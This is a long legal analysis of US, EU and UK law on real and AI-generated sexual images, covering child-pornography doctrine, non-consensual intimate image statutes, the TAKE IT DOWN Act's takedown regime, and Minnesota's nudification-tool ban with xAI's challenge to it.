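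All nine justices agreed in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the state could punish Ferber for selling sexual films of children. Under the usual test, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Justice Byron White thought this test did not fit because a film with some artistic merit can harm the child in it just as much. He linked the sale to the abuse in two ways. The film is a permanent record of the abuse and harms the child again as it circulates, and the money from sales gives producers a reason to make more. He thought such pictures had almost no value, and noted that a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked young.

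In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court used much the same reasoning to let states punish people who merely kept such pictures at home. In both rulings, the Court assumed that a real child had been in front of a camera.

### Pictures of children who do not exist

In 1996 Congress extended the ban to any computer-generated picture that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual act. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a wholly virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production", so neither of White's links to abuse applied. The provision was also overbroad, because it applied regardless of a work's merit and could have covered a film of *Romeo and Juliet*.

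The government argued that abusers might show virtual pictures to children, that the pictures might encourage abuse, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child. Kennedy replied that the state can't ban lawful speech just because it resembles unlawful speech. He also doubted that virtual pictures sustained the market for real ones, since few pornographers would risk prison if a legal substitute sold just as well. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but warned that the government's argument about proof might succeed if technology ever made virtual and real pictures impossible to tell apart.

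Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which made it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene picture of a minor in a sexual act, even if the minor does not exist. This approach was sounder because the Constitution does not protect obscenity, whether the people in it are real or invented. But the Supreme Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene films in his own home.

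That exception decided *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages. When the Justice Department announced his arrest, a senior official said that AI-generated abuse material "is still CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). The government conceded that none of the charged images showed a real child, and on 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the Constitution barred the government from prosecuting him for keeping them at home.

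Despite the ruling, Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court rejected a similar challenge by a man convicted of receiving obscene anime pictures, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images even if the children in them are fictional. How much the Anderegg ruling matters in practice will depend partly on the production charge. Anyone who generates such a picture at home both makes and possesses it, so a right to possess it gives him little protection if the state can punish him for making it.

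The judges had "some misgivings" about applying a precedent from 2002, but the government had repeated its old arguments without stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse. Two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, agrees that the law needs clarifying. The argument about proof is stronger now, since investigators can spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist. The 2002 Court also had no reason to consider a newer argument, that a model trained on images of real abuse has victims. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand verified abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. But this is a better reason to punish careless training than to treat every picture the model makes as a record of a particular child's abuse.

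### Adults and broken confidences

White's reasoning does not fit most intimate pictures of adults, because the person shown often agreed to the picture or took it herself. The harm starts when someone shares it. New Jersey passed an early law against such sharing in 2004, and by 2025 every state had one. Courts have mostly upheld these laws as protections of privacy, including in two rulings from 2019.

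In *State v. VanBuren*, prosecutors said that Rebekah VanBuren had accessed a man's Facebook account, found nude pictures another woman had sent him, and posted them publicly with the woman's name attached. Vermont's Supreme Court applied the strictest constitutional test and upheld the state's law against such disclosures. It compared nude pictures to medical and financial records, which the state can also forbid people to disclose. The court found the law narrow enough because it required an intent to harm or harass, covered only pictures a person could reasonably expect to stay private, and exempted disclosures in the public interest.

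VanBuren nonetheless went free. The woman was not in a relationship with the man when she sent the pictures, and prosecutors had no evidence that he had promised to keep them to himself, so the court found that she had no reasonable expectation of privacy. This seems hard on her, since the man had not published anything and she had no reason to expect a third person to break into his account.

*People v. Austin* involved a broader Illinois law that did not require intent to harm. Bethany Austin shared an online storage account with her fiancé, and nude pictures that a neighbour had sent him appeared on her tablet. After the couple separated, he told his family that she was crazy and had stopped doing housework. She responded with a letter giving her side and enclosed four of the pictures. The law required only that she shared the pictures deliberately, and knew or should have known that they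 were meant to stay private and that the neighbour had not consented.

The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to two. The majority applied a less demanding test than Vermont's court had, reasoning that the law regulated privacy and not the content of speech, since the same picture was lawful with consent. The dissenters answered that a law limited to sexual pictures depends on content. They were probably right, but Vermont's ruling suggests that a careful law can survive the stricter test too. Not requiring proof of a motive also had a practical advantage, because Austin could say that she only wanted to defend her reputation, and the harm to the neighbour was the same either way.

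Courts in Minnesota, Indiana and Texas later upheld similar laws. The Texas court had struck down the state's ban on photography with a sexual motive seven years earlier, but the newer law specified the kind of picture, the expectation of privacy and the harm.

These precedents are less useful against fakes. Austin and VanBuren exposed something real that another person had tried to keep private. Someone who makes a fake nude from a public holiday photograph reveals no secret and breaks no promise. Many states have rewritten their laws to include fakes, but covering fakes needs a different justification, such as the injury a convincing false picture causes. *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court's ruling on lies about military medals, leaves room for laws against lies that cause a definite injury.

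### How copyright owners get material removed

An intimate picture can stay online even after the person who posted it is convicted. Section 230 leaves a website little legal reason to remove it. Copyright owners have had a better tool since the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects a host from damages for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a proper complaint.

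The complainant must identify the copyrighted work and the copy, sign the complaint, and state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She must declare under penalty of perjury that she acts for the owner. The user can then send a counter-notice, and the host restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint can be liable for damages.

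In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban of Berkeley and two colleagues examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million sent over six months, nearly all to Google's web search. In about 4% of the sample, the work named in the complaint plainly did not match the material it targeted. At that rate, the full set would contain more than four million mistaken requests. Another 28% or so raised doubts, for example because the complaint was too vague or the copying might have been fair use. Doubtful requests aren't necessarily wrong, and no court had ruled on any of them, so the combined figure of nearly a third is not an error rate, though people often quote it as one. The researchers also found that users hardly ever sent counter-notices.

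The system is fast, however. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan and elsewhere tested it on X. They generated nude pictures of people who did not exist, posted 50 of them, and reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others.

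This was a small test of one platform, and X might have responded better to reports about pictures of real, recognisable women. But such a complete difference is hard to attribute to chance. The audit also gives some reason to worry about the copyright system. The US Copyright Office does not consider pictures made from prompts alone to have a human author, so X may have removed 25 pictures that nobody owned the copyright to.

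A victim can use this system only if she owns the copyright, which usually means she took the picture herself. Hosts may also forward her complaint to the person who posted the picture, which could give a stalker his victim's name and address.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, created federal crimes and a duty to remove intimate images published without consent. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the picture is real or a "digital forgery". If the picture shows an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and the picture must not concern a matter of public interest. If it shows a child, they must show an intent to humiliate, harass or abuse the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum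 prison sentence is two years for a picture of an adult and three for a picture of a child. Threatening to publish such a picture is also a crime.

The Act covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from a real picture. Lawyers may therefore argue over whether it still covers a fake with a large "AI-generated" label, although the label would do little to ease the distress of the woman shown. The Act is also limited to nudity and sexual conduct, so it usually doesn't cover a fake of a colleague in her underwear. Making a fake without publishing or threatening to publish it is not an offence under the Act.

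The removal duty took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. It applies to websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Congress borrowed the basic design from copyright but left out several of its safeguards:

| | Copyright, 1998 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Promptly | 48 hours |
| Complainant's statement | Good faith, with part of it under penalty of perjury | Good faith |
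| Reply by the person who posted | Counter-notice | None |
| Penalty for a knowingly false complaint | Damages | None in the Act |
| Other copies | No duty to look for them | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| If the host does nothing | The copyright owner can sue | The government can seek penalties; the victim cannot sue under the Act |

Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a complaint to contain only a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief good-faith statement that someone published it without consent, and contact details.

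The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and other large companies around the time the duty took effect, according to an FTC announcement (2026). The FTC also warned 12 companies offering nudification tools that they seemed to give victims no way to request removal and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but added that it had not formally found any violation. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which covers platforms that miss the deadline. These steps may have led companies to set up complaint forms, but they don't show how many pictures came down on time.

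Prosecutors have been more active. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake sexual images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September a judge sentenced James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he had stalked and threatened several women and posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children. Those crimes explain most of the sentence, since a single offence under the Act carries at most three years. The case is therefore a poor guide to how courts will treat someone who posts one fake and makes no threats. But Ohio had no law specifically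 about deepfakes, so the Act filled a gap.

Goodyear warns that similar laws without a private right to sue have produced few cases. If a platform doesn't answer a victim's complaint, she can report the platform to the FTC, but she can't make the agency act. A 2022 federal statute lets people sue whoever discloses their intimate pictures, but Congress wrote it with real pictures in mind.

### The dispute over wrongful removals

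The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups object that the TAKE IT DOWN Act rewards removal without review. The Foundation makes a similar argument against the NO FAKES Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act shields a platform from liability for removing a lawful picture in good faith, and its 48-hour deadline leaves little time to investigate consent, particularly for a small website. The removal duty also lacks the exception for matters of public concern that limits the Act's criminal offenses. Someone could demand the removal of a news photograph of a nude protest, or harass an adult performer by reporting pictures she had published herself. Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he planned to use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

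The Berkeley figures give this objection some support, since copyright complaints contained errors despite the sworn statement and the penalty for lying. But we can't use them to predict the error rate for complaints about intimate images, because companies sent most of the copyright complaints automatically, while complaints about intimate images more often come from the person shown.

Victims reply that delay causes most of the damage. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her Texas school made fake nudes of her from ordinary photographs and shared them on Snapchat. They stayed up for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. A system that keeps such a picture online while the two sides argue would have helped her little. A copyright-style counter-notice could make things worse, since it would let the person who posted the picture put it back unless she went to court.

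This reply justifies a short deadline better than it justifies having no appeal. Platforms could remove a picture at once, hear from the person who posted it afterwards, and keep the victim's details private. Such an appeal would help the protester and the performer without exposing someone like Berry again. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims and had long sought a federal criminal law, criticised the removal provision as open to misuse. Since 2018, victims in Australia have been able to complain to a public regulator, which can now order removal within 24 hours. An official looks at the picture before the state requires anyone to remove it, though the regulator needs enough staff to keep up.

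### One fake, five laws

Suppose a boy and a girl, both 15, are classmates. He copies her beach photograph from Instagram, uses an app to turn it into a realistic nude, and posts the result on a social network.

| Law | The boy | The social network |
|---|---|---|
| Child pornography law | A crime if the picture shows sexually explicit conduct; simple nudity may not be enough | Must report it to the national clearinghouse once it knows of it, but need not search for it |
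| Obscenity law of 2003 | A crime if the picture is obscene and shows such conduct | Liable only if it knowingly takes part |
| State law on intimate images | A crime in states that cover fakes of minors | Usually protected by Section 230 |
| Copyright | Probably infringed the photographer's copyright | Must remove it after a proper complaint or risk a lawsuit |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A crime if he meant to humiliate her, among other motives | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |

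The boy can't rely on the Anderegg ruling, because the girl in the picture is real. In 2002 Justice Kennedy expressly declined to rule on altered pictures of real children, and he thought they were closer to the images in Ferber's films. Several appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect such pictures. But Congress wrote the child pornography laws with adult abusers in mind, and some carry long minimum sentences, so a prosecutor may reasonably prefer a juvenile court and a lesser charge. If the boy never posts or threatens to post the picture, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply, and the harsher child pornography laws may be the only federal ones that do.

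The copyright complaint to the network must come from whoever took the beach photograph, which means the girl if it is a selfie or her mother if she took it. The photographer can complain without registering the photograph but would have to register it before suing the boy. The damages would probably be tiny for a holiday snapshot that had not been registered when he copied it.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, these questions don't matter, because the girl or someone acting for her can demand removal whoever took the original. Of the five, it is the most useful against the network, but it helps her less at school. If the boy posts the fake on Monday morning and she reports it at lunch, the network can lawfully leave it up until Wednesday lunchtime, by which time most of her year may have seen it. Pupils may also have saved it to their phones, and the Act does not require anyone to delete those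 copies. If one of them crops the picture and reposts it, it may no longer count as an identical copy, in which case she would have to send a new request. Whether she has a claim against the company that sold the boy the app is a separate question.

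## Bans on nudification tools and the limits of the camera comparison

The laws that apply to a fake nude of a classmate mostly deal with the person who posts it or the network that carries it. In 2026 lawmakers began to ban the software that makes such pictures, though they had seldom banned cameras. When Abigail Roberson found her face on a flour advertisement, she sued the mill and the box company, not the camera's maker.

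Sixteen websites that turn photographs of clothed people into nudes drew 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Many such sites were run by small, anonymous businesses that a state could hardly find. Then one of the best-known AI companies released a product that did something similar in public.

### The Grok pictures

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok and the image generator Grok Imagine. In late December 2025 his social network, X, began letting users edit posted pictures with Grok in one click. Many users asked Grok to alter ordinary photographs that women had posted so that the women appeared in bikinis or less. The results often appeared in public replies, where the women and their followers could see them.

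The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. From a sample of Grok's output, it estimated that Grok made about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Neither figure is limited to nudes. The Center included people in swimwear and underwear, and it could not tell who had consented or how revealing the original photographs were.

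X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into "bikinis, underwear and other revealing attire" (Levy and Ortutay, 2026). xAI changed its product for everyone within weeks, which Eastman could not have done with the Kodaks he had already sold.

The change did not end the misuse. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, cites xAI's own figures for 2026 from the company's complaint, including 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material, and 244 arrests. These numbers are hard to interpret because a company that looks harder for abuse will also report more of it.

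### Minnesota's HF 1606

Minnesota's legislature also considered other victims. In February 2026 three women told a House committee about a man they had known for years and trusted, who had used AI to make sexual pictures of them and more than 80 other women. One of his sources was a family photograph from a private Facebook account. The women did not know where the pictures had gone, so a right to have them removed from a particular website was of limited use.

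Minnesota's legislature passed its ban on nudification tools by 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it in May. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology*, it was the first outright ban in the country, though Texas and California had passed laws aimed at the tools' operators.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, usually known as HF 1606, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bans anyone from advertising such a service. The law puts no duty on the user. A separate Minnesota bill, *SF 5271* (2026), proposed to make it a crime to nudify a picture of someone else.

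Under HF 1606, a service nudifies a picture of an identifiable person if the result shows an intimate part that the original did not, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. The law uses the definition of intimate parts in the state's sexual assault statute. That definition includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast "of a human being", so the law can cover a picture that puts a fully dressed man in swimming trunks.

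The main exemption in HF 1606 is for services that require the user's "technical skill", meaning the substantial use of individual skill and judgement by a human creator to control the output. HF 1606 never mentions AI, so this exemption separates traditional photo editing from Grok. It resembles the Copyright Office's test for authorship, since typing a prompt alone neither gives a person ownership of the picture nor exempts the tool. The distinction may be hard to apply to programs such as Photoshop, which now offer both manual tools and text prompts.

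HF 1606 also omits several elements that earlier image laws required. It applies even if the person depicted consents, the provider does not know what the user is doing, or nobody publishes the result. Leaving out consent makes the law broader but also easier to implement in software, which can recognise a naked body much more reliably than it can determine whether the person agreed.

A person shown in a nudified picture can sue for up to three times actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". These penalties go into an account for victims of crime (Davis and Pampuch, *Act Summary*, 2026).

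xAI calculated that 100,000 prohibited images could cost a company $50 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law* (2026). The arithmetic is right, but the figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image, and no court has imposed even one. Still, HF 1606 gives no scale for choosing a smaller penalty. Copyright law reserves its highest award, $150,000 a work, for wilful infringement, while Minnesota's much higher maximum is available against a provider whose filter failed once despite its best efforts.

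HF 1606 expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged. Section 230 may help an app store that lists someone else's tool, but it probably helps xAI less, because xAI's own model makes the picture.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. Frank's *Order* (2026) reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. He cited the similar ruling against Christopher Kohls, who had challenged the state's election deepfake law.

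The US Justice Department then filed a statement in the case. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

Frank again refused to block the law on 4 September. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and again relied on the company's delay. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether the law was likely to be constitutional. Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026) reports that within days he also refused to suspend the law during an appeal.

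On 2 October the Eighth Circuit overrode him and put the law on hold while the appeal continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

In February the same appeals court had left Minnesota's election deepfake law in force because Mary Franson waited 16 months to challenge it, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Perhaps the judges thought a three-month delay was excusable. They may also have thought xAI had a stronger free speech argument, since courts normally consider the likely outcome before granting such an order. But because the court gave no reasons, the order is weak evidence that the ban will fail.

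Minnesota's nudification law affected people in the state before any court had examined its merits. xAI told the judge it would suspend features for users there because it feared the fines, according to MPR News (2026). Those users could therefore lose lawful uses, such as restoring an old family photograph. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* warns that state laws could split one national service into many versions.

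### The arguments about overbreadth

xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from spreading fake nudes of real people without consent. It objects to how much else the law covers. Its examples include pictures that contain no nudity in the ordinary sense, pictures with medical, artistic or journalistic value, and pictures that an adult asks for of herself. It adds that the state could rely on laws against sharing such images, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, instead of punishing a provider that bans nudification and enforces the ban.

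The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that HF 1606 regulates a tool, not speech. It argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can still take one, and that an artist can use software that requires skill. It compares laws against sharing the images to putting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. It also cites the Supreme Court's remark in *Grokster* that when too many people misuse a product, suing its distributor may be the only practical remedy.

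Minnesota's first argument is weak. Texas made a similar argument, that photography merely records light, and the judges answered that the First Amendment protects making a picture as well as showing it. A precedent from Minnesota also hurts the state's case. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the state's special tax on paper and ink, which are also tools, used by newspapers. Minnesota argues that the case is different because the newspaper was itself speaking, whereas xAI only supplies software to people who speak.

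The dispute over satire depends on the wording of HF 1606. xAI gives the example of a male politician shown as a shirtless strongman. The state first says this image would be lawful if someone made it without an automatic tool, which concedes that the ban can cover it. It then says that the law "fully exempts parody and satire", because nobody would believe a parody. But the test in HF 1606 is whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the politician, not whether they would believe that the event happened. A viewer could know that the scene is invented and still believe that the chest is the politician's.

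Minnesota has a better argument about the burden of proof. A company that asks a court to strike down a whole law must show that the law's unlawful applications substantially outweigh its lawful ones. The state notes that xAI gave figures for the abuse on its service but none for the protected pictures that the law would block. xAI has the data to estimate that number, so its failure to provide one weakens its case. A judge could also leave the law in place and let a satirist or a hospital challenge how it applies to them.

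HF 1606 is much narrower than the 1912 bill on faked photographs, which covered any untrue picture. But the courts that upheld laws on intimate images relied partly on the lack of consent, and HF 1606 applies whether or not the subject consented. An exception for pictures whose subject has given the provider verified consent would answer one of xAI's best objections. Limiting liability to companies that acted knowingly or carelessly would answer another, though victims would then have to prove what a company knew.

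### The European and British versions

The European Union's ban comes closer to that design. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 introduced the ban, which has applied since 2 December. It prohibits supplying AI systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, and supplying other AI systems without reasonable measures to prevent such output. The most serious violations of the AI Act carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

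Under the European rule, the company behind a general image generator can therefore comply by taking reasonable precautions, even if one prohibited picture gets through, whereas under HF 1606 each such picture is a violation. The European rule is fairer to careful companies, but regulators and judges will have to decide which precautions are reasonable, and that standard will change as models change. The ban has been in force for only a few days and has no enforcement record.

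Britain has addressed the problem through several laws. Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This covers the user whom HF 1606 leaves out, even if he never shows anyone the picture. The government also proposed, in its Crime and Policing Bill, to punish suppliers of tools designed for nudification. A test based on design would cover a website that advertises its ability to undress women, but probably not Grok, for which nudification was one use among many.

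For services like Grok, Britain relies more on the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Tool bans can also hinder safety testing. Developers need to check whether their models can produce images of child abuse, but making such images is a crime, so the Crime and Policing Bill would let authorised testers run these checks.

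### Suing the maker of the tool

An article in the *North Carolina Law Review* in March 2026 proposed that courts hold toolmakers responsible under the common-law rules for manufacturers, which would not require a new statute. Under those rules, a manufacturer can be liable for a design that creates a foreseeable danger if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Bystanders can sue as well as customers, which matters for fake nudes because the woman in the picture has usually never used the software.

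This approach avoids some of the problems with HF 1606. A court could ask what a careful company would have done, consider whether the woman consented, and award her damages for the harm. It also avoids the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox*, which limits liability for other people's copyright infringement and does not concern injuries to a person's dignity.

The plaintiff would need to show that a safer design was possible, and xAI's changes of January 2026 suggest that it was. Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove that a design was defective. But if xAI denied that a safer design was feasible, the plaintiff could use the changes to show that it was.

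Other obstacles are more serious. Product liability grew out of cases about exploding bottles and collapsing wheels, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to humiliation without physical injury. They also disagree about whether software is a product, though in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of an AI chatbot. Section 230 may be less of a barrier than it looks, since in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) a federal appeals court held that it did not protect Snapchat from a claim about the design of its own speed filter. A toolmaker can also argue that the user's deliberate misconduct caused the harm, but that argument is weaker when the company could foresee the misconduct and carried out the request itself.

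Lawsuits against xAI may test these questions. Five children have brought a class action in California over sexual images made from their photographs, two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters, and a British member of parliament has also sued. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims. But litigation is slow, and a small anonymous website may be unable to pay a judgment.

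### Choosing the right comparison

Both sides in the Minnesota case argue by analogy. xAI cites rulings that protect newspapers and people who distribute leaflets. Minnesota compares nudification software to lock picks, drug paraphernalia and guns without serial numbers. Each comparison is partly accurate.

In *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), the law professor Cass Sunstein explains that a judge who sees a resemblance between two cases must also find a principle that explains the result in the earlier case, then ask whether it covers the new one. Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard write in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) that an analogy draws attention to some features of a technology and away from others. Calling Grok a camera emphasises the user who makes a request, while calling it a commissioned artist emphasises the company that carries it out.

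The lock-pick comparison and the *Sony* rule both rest on the principle that the law should not ban a tool with substantial lawful uses. The result depends on what counts as the tool. Grok Imagine as a whole has many lawful uses, but its ability to undress real people has few. In 1984 the Court had no reason to judge a product and its individual capabilities separately, because Sony could not sell a Betamax that recorded baseball games but not *Bambi*. xAI has told the court that it can switch off the image-editing feature selectively, so a judge can assess that feature on its own.

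### What the provider can see

The company that runs a hosted model receives each request and can refuse it, so the lesson of *Sony* and the beach camera bans, that restricting a machine also stops its innocent users, applies less strongly. This control over requests also strengthens the lesson of the tape levy and the photocopying licence, that a rule works better when it binds a few companies that are easy to find.

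A company that must stop every prohibited picture has a strong reason to inspect everything its users ask for, including innocent requests, and to keep records in case a state sues. This reduces users' privacy, a concern that was part of the reason a German court refused GEMA the names of tape recorder buyers. A duty to refuse requests can be reasonable without also requiring the company to identify and keep records of everyone who makes them.

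### A machine made from other people's pictures

A developer copies millions of works to train an image model, whereas George Eastman could build a Kodak without copying anyone's photographs and Sony could build a Betamax without recording a film. This difference weakens the presumption in *Sony* that the maker has done nothing wrong before the customer uses the machine. The Texaco ruling on photocopied journals becomes more relevant because Texaco did the copying itself, although the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases found that training on books can be fair use.

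This difference supports claims by photographers and illustrators much better than claims by people shown in fake nudes. If a user uploads a woman's holiday photograph, she may have contributed nothing to the training data, and a model trained only on licensed material could produce an equally humiliating image. Training still matters to her because developers, unlike camera makers, can choose what their product learns from, and leaving out sexual images may reduce a model's ability to produce them.

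### Events that never happened

A camera records a real event, but a generated nude shows nothing that anyone could have seen and reveals nothing private. The public place rule and the rulings on intimate images therefore apply much less well to it. The older law on false endorsements, libel and imitation becomes more useful because it deals with untrue claims about a person.

It is harder to say whether anyone is injured when a user makes a fake nude and shows it to nobody. Someone who secretly photographs a woman undressing has intruded on her even if he never develops the film, but a fake can be made without going near her. Minnesota argues that the tool injures her dignity as soon as it makes the picture. Its narrower and more convincing argument is that a company that generates such a picture has already shared it by delivering it to the user. That argument works only if the company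 and the user are different people, but it fits the old distinction between making and publishing, and it justifies a rule for companies without requiring the law to punish private fantasies.

### Models that nobody controls

When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, users can run it on their own computers. No company receives the request or delivers the result, so the *Sony* rule regains most of its force.

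To address this, HF 1606 forbids services to let users "download" a tool for nudifying pictures, and the European ban covers supplying such a system. Both can bind a website that distributes models, which is easier to find than its visitors, but they can't remove the copies that people already have.

Open models therefore weaken the case for relying on a tool ban alone. Penalties high enough to make hosted services withdraw may push some of their customers toward software with no safeguards and no one to receive a complaint. For pictures made with such software, the law has to rely on pursuing whoever made the picture, whoever spread it and whoever kept it online after learning what it was, as it did in the age of the camera.
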